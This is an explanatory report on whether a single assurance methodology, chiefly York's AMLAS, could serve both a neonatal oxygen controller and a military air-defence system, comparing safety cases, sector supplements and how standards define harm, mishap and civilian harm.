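# Can one assurance methodology serve both military and pediatric-care autonomous systems?

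## What assurance is, and the two systems used as examples

Assurance means using argument and evidence to give people justified confidence that a system will behave acceptably in a stated setting. Engineers have long done this for aircraft, railways and nuclear plants, and have more recently begun to do it for autonomous systems, which are machines that act without a person approving each action. Armed forces and hospitals both use such machines. A weapons office and a children's ward share few habits and hardly any regulations, but each must decide whether it has good enough reason to rely on a machine before switching it on. An assurance methodology is a fixed order of steps for reaching that decision, with the documents that each step must produce. Whether one methodology could serve both settings depends on what assurance work involves and on the particular machines.

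### The basic vocabulary

Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a plain-language guide from the British defence ministry's research laboratory, says the purpose of assurance is to tell decision makers how much confidence the evidence supports. Assurance does not guarantee anything, but without it decision makers may use a system before it is safe or hold back one that would have done good.

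A small example, much simpler than an autonomous system, shows the parts. The monitor beside a baby's cot has an alarm that sounds when the oxygen in the baby's blood falls too low, and a hospital wants to know whether it can rely on that alarm. An engineer might set out the reasoning as follows, with figures invented for the purpose:

- Top claim: the alarm gives nurses enough warning to help a baby whose blood oxygen is falling.
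- Context: one named ward, with its present layout, staffing and make of sensor.
- Sub-claim 1: the alarm sounds within ten seconds of the reading dropping below 85%. Evidence: 500 bench tests with a simulated signal.
- Sub-claim 2: a nurse can hear the alarm from anywhere in the ward. Evidence: sound measurements during a busy day shift.
- Sub-claim 3: a nurse who responds to an alarm at 85% arrives before the baby comes to harm. Evidence: clinical studies and the ward's own records.

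This is a small assurance case, a written argument that links a top claim about a system to the evidence for it. Engineers call it a safety case when the claim is about safety. The line about context matters as much as the claims. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) stress in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* that a safety argument holds only while its stated context holds. If the hospital moves the monitor to a ward of single rooms with closed doors, the second sub-claim fails, even though the alarm is unchanged. The operating context is the people, places and conditions for which the assurance is meant to hold.

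A hazard is a state of the system that could lead to harm. Here, the hazard is that the alarm stays silent while the baby's oxygen is low. Each field has to decide for itself what counts as harm and to whom.

A property is a statement about a system's behaviour that someone can show to be true or false. The first sub-claim is a property, but "the alarm is reliable" is not yet one, because no test result would clearly contradict it. Dstl recommends describing behaviour in sentences that begin "the system should always" or "the system should never", which help writers make statements that can be checked.

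Verification means checking whether a system meets its stated requirements, and validation means checking whether those requirements are the right ones. The bench tests verify the ten-second limit, but they can't show whether ten seconds, or 85%, is the right figure for a sick baby. An alarm can pass every bench test and still come too late, so the third sub-claim needs clinical evidence.

Evidence comes from how a team built the system (the team's working methods, records and track record) and from tests of the finished product. Dstl advises teams to also look for evidence against their own claim by trying to make the system misbehave, and suspects that a team that finds none has not looked hard enough. How much evidence is enough depends on how likely a failure is, how bad it would be, how many copies of the system will run, and for how long. Dstl's guide gives no formula for this and describes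 the question as unanswered.

Autonomous systems are harder to assure. In a conventional system, an engineer can break a requirement such as "warn the nurse in time" into small pieces and test each one. A system that has to cope with situations nobody listed in advance tends to start from a vague requirement, and if it learns from examples, part of the requirement exists only in the training data. Each piece of evidence may be sound, but the pieces are harder to combine into an assurance case.

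### The oxygen controller

The first of the two systems is a controller that automatically adjusts the oxygen given to premature babies in neonatal intensive care. About 25,000 babies a year in Europe are born before 28 completed weeks of pregnancy, according to *Effects of closed-loop automatic control of the inspiratory fraction of oxygen* (Maiwald, Niemarkt and colleagues, 2019), the protocol for a large trial of these controllers. Most of the babies need extra oxygen. The nerve networks that drive their breathing are immature, so they often stop breathing for short spells and their blood oxygen drops. A nurse can turn the oxygen up when this happens and back down as the baby recovers, but few units have the staff to do this as often as the babies need it.

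A closed-loop controller takes over the adjusting. It reads a pulse oximeter, which shines light through the skin to estimate oxygen saturation, the percentage of the blood's haemoglobin that is carrying oxygen. It then calculates how much oxygen the baby's breathing gas should contain, from the 21% in ordinary air upwards, and the ventilator or other breathing device changes the mixture. *Closed-Loop Automated Oxygen Control in Preterm Infants Receiving Non-Invasive Respiratory Support* (Kaltsogianni, Dassios and Greenough, 2025) describes several designs. Some follow written rules, while others use proportional-integral-derivative control, a standard engineering technique that calculates each correction from how far the reading is off target, how long it has been off, and how fast it is changing.

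People choose the controller's target. In the trial, Maiwald and colleagues required each unit to have a written guideline setting a target range within 87–95% saturation. They encouraged staff to adjust the oxygen by hand whenever the automatic setting looked wrong, and told them to change the controller's settings or suspend it if it made the oxygen swing up and down. Doctors and nurses are therefore in charge throughout, though they do not approve each change it makes. Parents had to give written consent before a baby could join the trial.

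An oxygen controller can benefit both the baby and nurses with too many cots to watch, but the baby can be harmed by too little oxygen or too much. *Oxygen Saturation Targeting in the Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* (Almudares, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) reports the pooled results of five trials with 4,965 infants, which compared a saturation target of 85–89% with one of 91–95%. At the lower target, more babies died (19.9% against 17.1%) and more developed a severe bowel disease (9.2% against 6.9%), but fewer needed treatment for retinopathy of prematurity, an eye disease that can blind (10.9% against 14.9%). No target is free of risk, and a controller that holds its target perfectly will carry out whatever compromise between these risks the unit has chosen.

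Recent evidence shows that these controllers do what their makers specify (verification), but not that this protects babies (validation). In one study reviewed by Kaltsogianni and colleagues, with 35 infants, the typical baby spent 81% of the time in the target range under automatic control and 58% under manual control. Most such studies lasted a day or less, and one longer trial found more time below the target in the first days of life. Engineers made time in range a requirement because they believed it would protect babies. *Automatic versus manual control of oxygen and neonatal clinical outcomes* (Franz, Maiwald and colleagues, 2026) tested that belief on 1,082 extremely preterm infants in 32 units in China, Germany, the Netherlands and the UK. Death or serious lung, bowel or eye disease occurred in 39% of babies with the controller and 41% without it, a difference that chance could easily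 produce.

The controller may still help the babies despite that result. The trial stopped early, at less than half its planned size, because it recruited too few patients, and its margin of error includes both a benefit as large as the trial's designers hoped for and a modest harm. Franz and colleagues found no sign that the controller injured anyone, recorded four serious software incidents without apparent harm, and concluded that long-term use to relieve staff might be considered safe. This changes the top claim of an assurance case, because the evidence gives decent support to the claim that the controller reduces the nurses' workload without adding to the baby's risk, but not yet to the claim that it improves the baby's chances.

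Dstl reserves "autonomous" for systems that can respond to situations nobody programmed or anticipated, and would class a rule-following oxygen controller as highly automated. A broader definition that includes the controller is more useful for comparing the two sectors, because the controller repeatedly changes a baby's treatment without anyone approving each change, which is why a hospital wants assurance.

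### The air-defence system

The second system is a generic air-defence system of the type that guards a military base or a warship. Radar and cameras track objects flying towards the base or ship. Software classifies each object as a missile, drone, friendly aircraft or bird, and ranks those that look like threats. The system then fires a gun or an interceptor missile at them. In automatic mode, an operator watches and can stop the system but does not approve each shot, because an attack may leave only seconds to respond or may involve more objects than a person could judge one at a time.

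The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Operator-supervised systems are a subtype designed to let operators stop an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three again before fielding. Operator-supervised systems that defend occupied bases or crewed vessels against sudden or massed attack are exempt from this extra review if they select only materiel (equipment, not people) as targets, though they still need the ordinary approvals.

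The category depends on how a force uses the machine as well as on what the machine can do. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius drone, which can reportedly carry out a whole attack by itself. But its maker said in 2023 that an operator made the final decision on each target. The same problem arises with an air-defence system that has one mode in which a person approves every shot and another in which nobody does. Evidence from the first mode may count for little in the second, so the assurance case has to name the mode as part of its context.

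The people on the base or ship benefit from the system, and they are the first to be hurt if it misses an incoming missile. If it fires at the wrong object, the victims may be friendly aircrew or civilians. Gallego (2026), a US senator writing to the Secretary of Defense about autonomous weapons in general, listed American service members, allied forces and civilians in the host country among those at risk. If an attacking aircraft has a crew, a successful shot may kill them, and their deaths can be part of the intended effect, whereas the oxygen controller is not meant to harm anyone.

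Unlike the pediatric system, the military system may also face an enemy who tries to deceive its sensors. The Department of Defense lists jamming, false signals and decoys among the causes of failure, alongside human error and faulty code. Gallego warns that an enemy might deliberately cause a friendly-fire incident to turn a host country against American forces.

A commander decides to activate the system and sets limits on where, when and against what it may fire, and an operator supervises it. The Department of Defense requires everyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon to take appropriate care and to obey the law of war, applicable treaties, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement. These requirements may change. In June 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, and Gallego wrote out of concern that a hurried revision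 would leave less time for testing. No replacement text appears to have become public by December 2026, so the 2023 definitions are still the ones to use.

Most military software is very different from the air-defence system. Armed forces also use AI for logistics, maintenance and paperwork. Lawrence and Vincent (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, report on one such project, which will help to classify and handle sensitive documents. Directive 3000.09 does not cover systems of that type, or unarmed vehicles. This report uses air defence as its example because it is the hard case, in which a machine destroys things by design and may kill people when it works as intended. Finding a methodology that could serve both a document classifier and an oxygen controller would prove little, since both are meant to work without injuring anyone.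 If a methodology did not fit air defence, hospitals and armies might still be able to share assurance methods for other systems.

### Process, form and content

"Sharing a methodology" can mean three different things, and people can easily agree to one and assume they have agreed to all three.

The process is the order of the steps and the documents each step must produce. A process might require a team to describe the operating context, list the hazards, write the requirements, gather evidence and then assemble the case. One candidate is AMLAS, the six-stage method of Paterson and colleagues for components that learn from data. To serve both fields, a process would have to let a neonatal device maker and a weapons developer follow the same steps in the same order, and produce documents that give each what it needs to decide.

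The form of the argument is the assurance case with the particulars taken out. Engineers write such forms as patterns, with curly brackets marking the blanks, as in "{system} keeps {hazard} acceptably rare in {operating context}". One team can fill this in as "the controller keeps prolonged low blood oxygen acceptably rare in this ward", and another as "the air-defence system keeps shots at friendly aircraft acceptably rare around this base". Both sentences make sense, but that is little evidence that the pattern suits both sectors. Paterson and colleagues value patterns because they save effort and spread good practice, but they warn that reusing an argument where it does not fit can be dangerous. The question is whether a pattern that makes a sound argument in one sector is still sound, and leaves out nothing important, when someone fills its blanks from the other.

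The content is the set of properties that must hold. For the neonatal system, these specify the saturation range, how much of the time it must be maintained, and for which babies. For the weapon system, they specify which objects it may fire at and which it must never fire at. The question is whether the two systems share any required properties once these are stated precisely enough to check, or share only general words such as "reliable" and "safe". Someone also has to choose the properties, and it is not clear that an author of a general methodology, who may know neither neonatal medicine nor the law of war, is in a position to do so.

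## A method already used in both sectors: the six stages of AMLAS

The University of York developed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) for no particular sector. Public bodies in British health care and British defence have since referred developers to it, so it is an example of one method used in both fields. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) set out the first version in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. Two people from Dstl and one from NHS Digital, which at the time ran national IT for the health service in England, reviewed the draft.

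AMLAS covers only the parts of a system that learn from data. It is designed mainly for supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples before it is used. Paterson and colleagues say that large language models were not their main concern.

The oxygen controllers described earlier do not learn from data, so AMLAS does not apply to them. To take a controller through the stages, suppose its maker adds a learned component that judges whether a sudden low reading is genuine or caused by the baby kicking the sensor. In the air-defence system, the obvious learned component is the software that classifies approaching objects.

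### The six stages

Each stage uses some documents as inputs and produces others. At the end of the stage, the team uses these documents to fill in an argument pattern, and the completed patterns together make up the component's safety case. The table follows the 2021 guidance.

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | What the pattern leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements for the whole system; descriptions of the system, its surroundings and the component | The safety requirements that fall to the component | The names and details of all these; whether the system requirements are right (an assumption) |
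| 2. Requirements | The component's safety requirements | Measurable requirements for the model; results of checking them | Why the measures are a fair translation; any kinds of requirement besides performance and robustness |
| 3. Data | The measurable requirements | Requirements for the data, with reasons; three data sets; a log of how the team made them; results of checking them | What the data must contain, and why that is enough |
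| 4. Learning | The measurable requirements; data for development and internal testing | The model; a log of design decisions; internal test results | Limits such as cost and computing power; why the test results are good enough |
| 5. Verification | The measurable requirements; the model; data that the developers have not seen | Verification results and a log | Whether to use tests, mathematical proof or both; whether the test platform resembles the real one |
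| 6. Deployment | The model; the system requirements and descriptions; scenarios of real use | A log of errors to expect; results of tests in the full system | Which scenarios represent real use; how the system should respond to errors |

Scoping determines how much of the system's safety depends on the component. Paterson and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that must obey stop signs. The team decides how many missed signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent human driver. It then works out how many signs the car will pass, how many camera frames will show each one, and the car's stopping distance. These figures lead to a requirement that the component detect any stop sign within 80 metres in 95% of frames.

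Hawkins and colleagues tell teams to take into account backups and human supervision, which can reduce the performance required of the component. A nurse who looks at the baby whenever an alarm sounds is one such backup. In the air-defence system's automatic mode, the operator may have only seconds to notice a wrong classification, so the team could rely on supervision much less.

At the requirements stage, the team turns the component's requirements into measures that suit a learned model. For the stop signs, Paterson and colleagues choose mean average precision, a standard score from 0 to 1 that combines how many signs the model finds, how many of its detections are correct and how accurately it places them. The model must score at least 0.90 (performance), even in rain, fog or glare or when the sign is partly hidden (robustness).

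A single score can hide the errors that matter most. Hawkins and colleagues warn against relying too much on any one measure, and point out that mistaking a 40 mph sign for a 30 mph sign is much less dangerous than mistaking it for a 70 mph sign. Paterson and colleagues accept that their team would have to show separately that a score of 0.90 satisfies each of the original requirements. In air defence, mistaking a bird for a drone wastes an interceptor, but mistaking an airliner for a missile may kill everyone on board.

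Some of a learned system's requirements exist only in its training data, so a team using AMLAS checks that data for relevance (whether the examples resemble what the system will meet), completeness (whether they cover the range of conditions), accuracy (whether the labels are right) and balance (whether each kind of example appears often enough). Complete coverage is rarely possible. Hawkins and colleagues calculate that 43 kinds of road sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction give 16,856 combinations. A team that can't cover them all must explain why the gaps don't matter. As an example of imbalance, Hawkins and colleagues cite a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure, for which men supplied 93.6% of the training data although hospitals would use it for women too.

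During the learning stage, developers usually produce many candidate models and choose among those that meet the requirements. Five models might all reach the minimum accuracy for every class of object, while each does best on a different class. Hawkins and colleagues describe the choice as a trade-off that may be made differently in town and in the country. For the baby, the choice could be between a model that misses more real drops in oxygen and one that gives unneeded oxygen in response to more false ones.

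People independent of the developers then verify the model. They look for realistic conditions that make it fail, such as a half-hidden sign in fog and poor light. For some models they can also use formal verification, a mathematical proof that the model has a stated property. Engineers have used it to make sure that a neural-network version of ACAS Xu, which advises drones how to steer away from collisions, gives consistent alerts. But the proven property may have little to do with real conditions. If engineers prove that a model's answer stays the same when each pixel changes by less than 0.06, they still know little about how the model performs in rain.

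Hawkins and colleagues leave two claims at this stage undeveloped, so the team has to supply the whole argument for both. The first is that the test platform is enough like the real system, and the second is that the mathematical model used in a proof is enough like the learned model and its surroundings. Air-defence developers can seldom test against a real attack, so the claim about the test platform may be among the hardest to support in their assurance case.

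At deployment, the team installs the model in the full system and tests it again in realistic scenarios. It also predicts the model's errors and designs the system to tolerate them. For example, if a pedestrian disappears from a few frames, the car can ignore the change, because people do not vanish. Monitors check that the team's assumptions still hold, so a car whose pedestrian detector works only in daylight can hand control to the driver when it gets dark.

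In the 2025 version, Paterson and colleagues give more weight to what happens after deployment. They describe an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer that could correctly detect a cancer but mark too little of the tissue. The original analysis had missed this hazard. When deployment revealed it, the team returned to the hazard analysis that informs stage 1.

### The values come in before stage 1

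A team that uses AMLAS takes the safety requirements for the whole system as given. Hawkins and colleagues expect domain experts or regulations to supply them, along with the acceptable level of risk. The stage 1 pattern includes an explicit assumption that these requirements are correct, and the argument for that assumption belongs in the safety case for the whole system.

A team could therefore follow all six stages and still produce a machine that injures people nobody had thought to protect. If the requirements for the air-defence system mention friendly military aircraft but not airliners, the developers will define their classes, collect their data and plan their tests around those requirements, and the completed argument may look sound. The team can return to its hazard analysis from a later stage, as in the prostate case, but only if someone recognises that misclassifying an airliner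 is a hazard.

Some value judgements also arise within the stages. Doctors and drivers decide case by case how much risk is tolerable, and society mostly accepts this. Hawkins and colleagues note that when a learned component takes over the task, people have to settle such questions at the design stage, usually in discussions between developers and domain experts. The developers may not realise that they are making a value judgement when they choose what looks like a technical setting. An alarm threshold, for example, can determine how many false alarms ward staff must tolerate to catch one more sick baby.

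York also has a method for the whole system, called SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments). Lloyd's Register Foundation's *AAIP launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous systems* describes it as an eight-stage process that sits above AMLAS and leads to a safety case for the system in its environment. Paterson and colleagues advise teams to combine AMLAS with SACE or with a sector's own standard, such as the car industry's ISO 21448. SACE gives a team a process for the work that has to come before stage 1. But it is as general as AMLAS, so a children's hospital and a weapons developer would each still have to decide whom to protect and from what.

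### Health care: a review and a supplement

*Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems* (Laher, Brackstone and colleagues, 2022) reports a study led by NHS Digital of whether AMLAS suits health care. The study team held three one-hour online workshops with each of two manufacturers. One makes software that acts as a second reader of mammograms, alongside a radiologist. The other predicts which patients are likely to need unplanned care, so that its staff can coach them in managing their health.

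Both companies accepted that a component's safety depends on the system around it, and their approach to verification matched AMLAS. But neither derived its model's requirements from the hazards of the whole system or set safety requirements for its data. They judged safety mostly by performance scores. The company that predicts unplanned care aimed for an "area under the curve" above 0.80. This score measures how well a model separates two groups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The mammogram company found it hard to distinguish better performance from better safety, though it added that safety in the clinic depends on more than scores.

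Laher and colleagues concluded that AMLAS was appropriate for health care with a supplement. The parent project had asked whether health care needed its own version, and the University of York's *Safety Assurance FRamework for Machine Learning in the Healthcare Domain (SAFR)* says it did not, partly because AMLAS "aligns closely with actual practice". That is a generous reading of the workshops, since the companies departed from AMLAS in the steps that connect a model's errors to harm.

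The review shows that two companies found the method sensible and believed they could follow it. It is weak evidence for anything more, because its authors included staff from two companies and Ibrahim Habli, who helped to write AMLAS, and because the York programme that developed AMLAS funded the work. In the University of York's *Supporting technology adopters to assure the safety of the autonomous systems*, Shakir Laher, the review's lead author, gives a practical reason for adopting the method: NHS Digital might have arrived at a similar process by itself, but never had the dedicated resources to do so as quickly.

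In February 2023, NHS Digital published *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning*, a short document for manufacturers to read alongside AMLAS. It is a working example of a sector supplement, which tells users of a general methodology what to add or change in one field. Much of the guidance covers who should take part. Healthcare professionals should help to describe the clinical pathway and define the scope at stage 1, develop requirements at stage 2, judge the data at stage 3, and write scenarios and assess the system in practice at stage 6. Manufacturers may also involve them at other stages, but the guidance lists no role for them at stage 4, where the choice between candidate models can decide which patients are affected by errors.

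NHS Digital also warns that a high-performing model is not necessarily safe. A model can score very well on typical cases and still miss rare conditions if the data contains too few of them. Some requirements, such as trust and explainability, are hard to express as scores. The supplement calls these "soft constraints". Engineers, clinicians and safety specialists should define them together for each use and add them at stage 2, where the AMLAS pattern allows further kinds of requirement.

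NHS Digital tells manufacturers to consider bias under all four AMLAS headings for judging data, because it has no heading of its own. Manufacturers should set data requirements that protect particular groups of patients, such as ethnic groups, and should not assume that a hospital's past records are free of bias. They should also set a requirement for data drift, which occurs when the patients or conditions a model is used on come to differ from those in its training data. The manufacturer and the hospital need to agree who will watch for drift.

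The supplement refers to AMLAS claims by number, and some of those numbers changed between the 2021 and 2025 versions. It tells manufacturers to consider routine monitoring under claim G6.3, which concerns safety during operation in the 2021 version but integration testing in the 2025 version. It places changes to the model under G6.8, which the 2025 pattern no longer contains. Someone has to revise a sector supplement whenever the general method changes, or users will attach their evidence to the wrong claim.

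NHS Digital's supplement covers health care as a whole and does not mention children, so the maker of a neonatal device would need further guidance. According to *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025), the two NHS standards that govern clinical safety cases for software do not define how to provide evidence about interpretability or drift. The supplement raises both subjects, but a manufacturer can't tell from the standards how much evidence would be enough.

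### A sepsis system and the trouble with the early stages

*Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) applies AMLAS to the AI Clinician, a research system for treating sepsis, a severe infection with organ failure. The system recommends doses of intravenous fluids and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. It learned from hospital records through reinforcement learning, which lies outside the main focus of AMLAS. The model received a reward when a patient survived for 90 days and a penalty when a patient died.

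To complete stages 1 and 2, the team had to define what makes a recommendation unsafe. Experts disagree on the best treatment for sepsis, and there is no good simulator for exploring the limits without endangering patients. The team therefore used expert opinion and published research to define four scenarios of apparent underdosing or overdosing. One scenario was giving the maximum dose of vasopressors to a patient whose blood pressure is already high. Doctors have no agreed cut-off for "high" or "low", so the team repeated its analysis with a range of values.

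Festor and colleagues then retrained the model with an extra penalty for decisions that matched a scenario. The doctors in the records made such decisions at 21,489 of 984,269 points (2.2%). The original model recommended them 20,079 times and the retrained model 18,929 times, 12% fewer than the doctors.

How much this improvement means depends on whether the scenarios are right. Another of the four scenarios was giving no vasopressors and little or no fluid to a patient with low blood pressure, which doctors did in 54% of the cases where pressure was low. Unless they neglected more than half of these patients, the scenario includes much reasonable care. Festor and colleagues suggest that doctors may have tolerated low pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well, and that the records probably include some people at the end of life.

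The team also used the hospital records to estimate a score for each way of treating patients, based mainly on survival at 90 days. The retrained model scored 90, the original model 99.5 and the doctors about 0. These scores depend on the rewards and penalties the team chose, and the added penalties help to explain the retrained model's lower score. The team did not assess whether the decisions it had labelled unsafe led to worse outcomes for patients, and it left out the data and deployment stages. Two of its members had helped to write AMLAS. The study is still useful as a record of where the work was difficult. Paterson and colleagues cite it for the same reason and say that stages 1 and 2 required clinicians, developers and safety engineers to work closely together. A team working on the oxygen controller would face a similar difficulty, since the trials described earlier found no saturation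 target that avoids every harm.

### Defence: flight safety and naval sensors

The Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (notice MAA/RN/2025/04, 2025) advises people who design and certify British military aircraft. It lists AMLAS as one of four pieces of industry guidance to consider, along with the European aviation regulator's AI roadmap, a process standard still in preparation, and a set of safety objectives from the Safety-Critical Systems Club. Developers are free to use something else, and the Authority does not report how well AMLAS has worked.

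The notice covers AI that can affect an aircraft's flight path, propulsion or safety features, and includes a section on air traffic equipment. Much of the advice would be familiar to an AMLAS user. The Military Aviation Authority recommends that early projects use models that learn from large, high-quality data sets and then stay fixed. It wants clear performance targets for the operating context, and suggests conventional software monitors to keep the whole system within bounds. Where AI replaces existing software or a human decision, it may be appropriate to require that the AI perform at least as well. Developers can't rely on testing alone, because nobody can test every foreseeable condition.

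This guidance does not cover the choice of targets. The developer of an armed drone could use it to argue that the drone is unlikely to crash into a village, but it does not address whether the software can tell a military lorry from an ambulance. The Military Aviation Authority refers developers to the Ministry of Defence's ethical principles for AI, in a separate policy called JSP 936, but singles out reliability as the most important principle for air safety. The notice is evidence that a military regulator thinks AMLAS worth considering as a way to prevent accidents. It does not support using AMLAS for decisions to attack, and it offers no guidance on ground-based guns and missiles.

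Some naval work is closer to the air-defence example. UDT's *Evaluation of an assurance framework for naval electro-optic-based machine learning applications* (2026) is a conference programme entry for a talk by Rajiv Murali, a product safety engineer at the defence company Thales UK. The talk was about how to align assurance with AMLAS for machine learning used with naval electro-optic sensors, such as cameras. The requirements would become stricter as people moved from approving decisions to supervising them.

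The programme also lists two techniques for finding hazards. STPA deals with malfunctions, while SOTIF deals with systems that work as designed but in unsuitable conditions. SOTIF comes from ISO 21448, the car-industry standard that Paterson and colleagues give as an example of sector-specific guidance, so at least one naval developer has found a use for a method written for road vehicles. A defence company is evidently working with AMLAS on sensors of a kind that could help identify a target, but the entry has only four bullet points and no results, and it does not show whether anyone has completed a safety case for such a sensor.

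### Whether AMLAS makes systems safer

A method can be usable in both sectors without making systems safer. None of the studies above compares systems built with AMLAS to similar systems built without it. Festor and colleagues come closest, because they recorded fewer unsafe recommendations after retraining with added penalties. But another team could have added the same penalties without AMLAS, and the result depends on Festor and colleagues' own list of scenarios.

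Paterson and colleagues claim only "some evidence of applicability" in various sectors. They describe a complete application to a wildfire alert system, and they welcome independent work such as the safety case that Borg and colleagues wrote for an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians. In their own case studies, still under way in 2025, Paterson and colleagues examine whether AMLAS is feasible and whether it produces a clear safety case. A clear case helps whoever has to approve the system, but it does not establish that fewer people will be hurt. Direct evidence of that would be hard to get, because serious accidents are rare and few organisations would build the same system twice for a comparison.

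Paterson and colleagues leave several questions open, including how to define precise measures for the safety of learned components, how to justify the data criteria on safety grounds, and how to monitor a system so that its requirements and evidence stay valid throughout its life. Research in one sector could help the other with monitoring, since a hospital and an air-defence unit both need to know when conditions no longer match those in the training data. Measures of safety are less likely to transfer. The sepsis team could not have found its cut-offs by following AMLAS more closely, because doctors had not agreed on what safe treatment was.

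## Deciding what counts as harm and who is protected

AMLAS starts from safety requirements written by someone else, who needs a list of hazards to write them. That list depends on what its author counts as harm, and to whom. Most people would readily agree about both on a neonatal ward. In air defence, a pilot's death may be an accident, a crime or the intended result, depending on who the pilot was and what the aircraft was doing.

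### The standards side by side

Medical device makers work to ISO 14971, the international standard for managing device risks. American weapons developers use the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), known as MIL-STD-882E, which gained a definition of civilian harm in 2023. British weapons developers use Def Stan 00-056. The Ministry of Defence's policy *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, includes that standard's definition of "safe".

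| Standard | Term | Meaning | What the wording leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 14971 (2019 edition) | Harm | Injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment | Whether anyone intended or consented to the injury |
| MIL-STD-882E | Mishap | Events that result in unintentional death, injury, illness or damage | Intended deaths, and perhaps deaths that someone foresaw and accepted |
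| MIL-STD-882E, as amended in 2023 | Civilian harm | Death or injury of civilians, or damage to civilian objects, from military operations during hostilities | Friendly forces, enemy forces and peacetime |
| Def Stan 00-056 | Safe | Freedom from unacceptable or intolerable levels of harm | Who is harmed, and who decides what is acceptable |

Under ISO 14971, a cut made by a surgical robot counts as an injury like any other, and the manufacturer has to show that the benefit outweighs it. The 2019 edition defines benefit to include better patient management as well as better health, so relief for overworked nurses can count as a benefit of the oxygen controller.

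MIL-STD-882E counts harm as a mishap only if it is "unintentional", so weapons engineers can do ordinary safety work on a missile without treating the deaths of its intended targets as mishaps. Many cases are easy to classify. If an air-defence system mistakes an airliner for a missile and shoots it down, the deaths are a mishap even if the operator was willing to let the system fire, because nobody meant to kill the passengers.

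A harder case is a commander who knows that the wreckage of a drone may fall on a village, and accepts this because the drone is heading for a full barracks. If the wreckage kills a farmer, the death was unwanted but foreseen. Philosophers and lawyers have long argued over whether people intend the side effects they foresee, and the standard does not settle the matter. It counts environmental damage from planned events as a mishap but has no such provision for harm to people. The farmer's death is therefore only arguably a mishap, even though pollution of the farmer's field by a planned firing would clearly be one.

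The Department of Defense defines safety as freedom from conditions that can cause death, injury or damage. The definition does not include the word "unintentional", and under a literal reading no loaded weapon could be safe. The British definition is more flexible, but it allows two different safety cases. An engineer can leave the attackers' deaths out of the argument without explanation, or treat them as an acceptable level of harm, which requires explaining why they are acceptable.

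Habli (2025), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, sorts harm by intent, treating unintended harm as an accident and malicious harm as a security event. Surgery is neither, because the surgeon cuts the patient deliberately but may be justified by the expected clinical benefit. Shooting down an attacking aircraft is also deliberate and may also be justified. But the surgeon injures and helps the same person, whereas the air-defence crew kills one person to protect another, so the justification has to come from outside medicine.

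### Civilian harm in the American standard

The 2023 amendment grew out of a Pentagon plan to reduce civilian harm, approved in August 2022. As Hales reported in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (2023), the plan called for safety reviews of future weapons to consider features that protect civilians, such as the ability to abort a weapon after launch or adjust the size of its explosion. The amendment also added civilian-harm requirements to its examples of what a weapons programme should identify and pass on to its contractors.

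The definition of civilian harm does not contain the word "unintentional", so it covers the farmer if the interception takes place during hostilities. But Hales lists no change to the definition of a mishap, so a contractor could treat the farmer's death as a matter for the specification and never enter it in the hazard log, where someone would have to assess the risk and formally accept it.

The standard's restriction to hostilities is also odd. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)*, quote the Pentagon's policy on civilian harm, whose definition covers military operations generally. If a military crew mistakenly shot down an airliner in peacetime, the deaths would count as civilian harm under the policy but apparently only as a mishap under the standard.

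Engineers need information about civilian life near a target before they can write useful requirements for protecting it. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reports that the Trump administration ended the civilian-harm programme in 2025. Rose and Allam (2026), in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*, report that American forces have killed hundreds of noncombatants since then and that the reaction may lead to a partial restoration of the programme. The programme was supposed to help people apply the definition in the amended standard, the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), which a commercial catalogue still lists as current.

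Official statistics also depend on who is included. According to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026), the Pentagon's total of civilian deaths for 2025 left out everyone killed in airstrikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. A developer who used the total to estimate how often American attacks kill civilians would leave out those deaths too.

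### The target as a person affected

JSP 936, which the Ministry of Defence calls its principal policy framework for adopting AI safely and responsibly, has five ethical principles: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. A hospital could adopt nearly all of this. Human-centricity means assessing a system's effects on people, good and bad, throughout its life. For the Ministry of Defence, those people include a group that hospitals do not have.

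Teams must identify everyone who interacts with the system or is affected by it, such as ministry personnel, civilians and "targets of military action". For each group, the team must assess the system's impact, make its effects as positive as possible, and show that the positive effects outweigh any negative ones. MIL-STD-882E lists personnel and the public among those engineers should consider, but does not mention the enemy.

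Three paragraphs later, the Ministry of Defence separates harmful effects from the intended military effects of a weapon. The team must therefore assess how an attacking pilot is treated, but the pilot's death in a successful interception is not a harmful effect. The pilot still has some protection, because a list of things teams should consider, taken from the ministry's policy on human security and placed between the two passages, includes minimising "unnecessary physical harm". Killing the pilot may be necessary to stop the attack, but firing at the pilot's parachute afterwards would be unnecessary harm.

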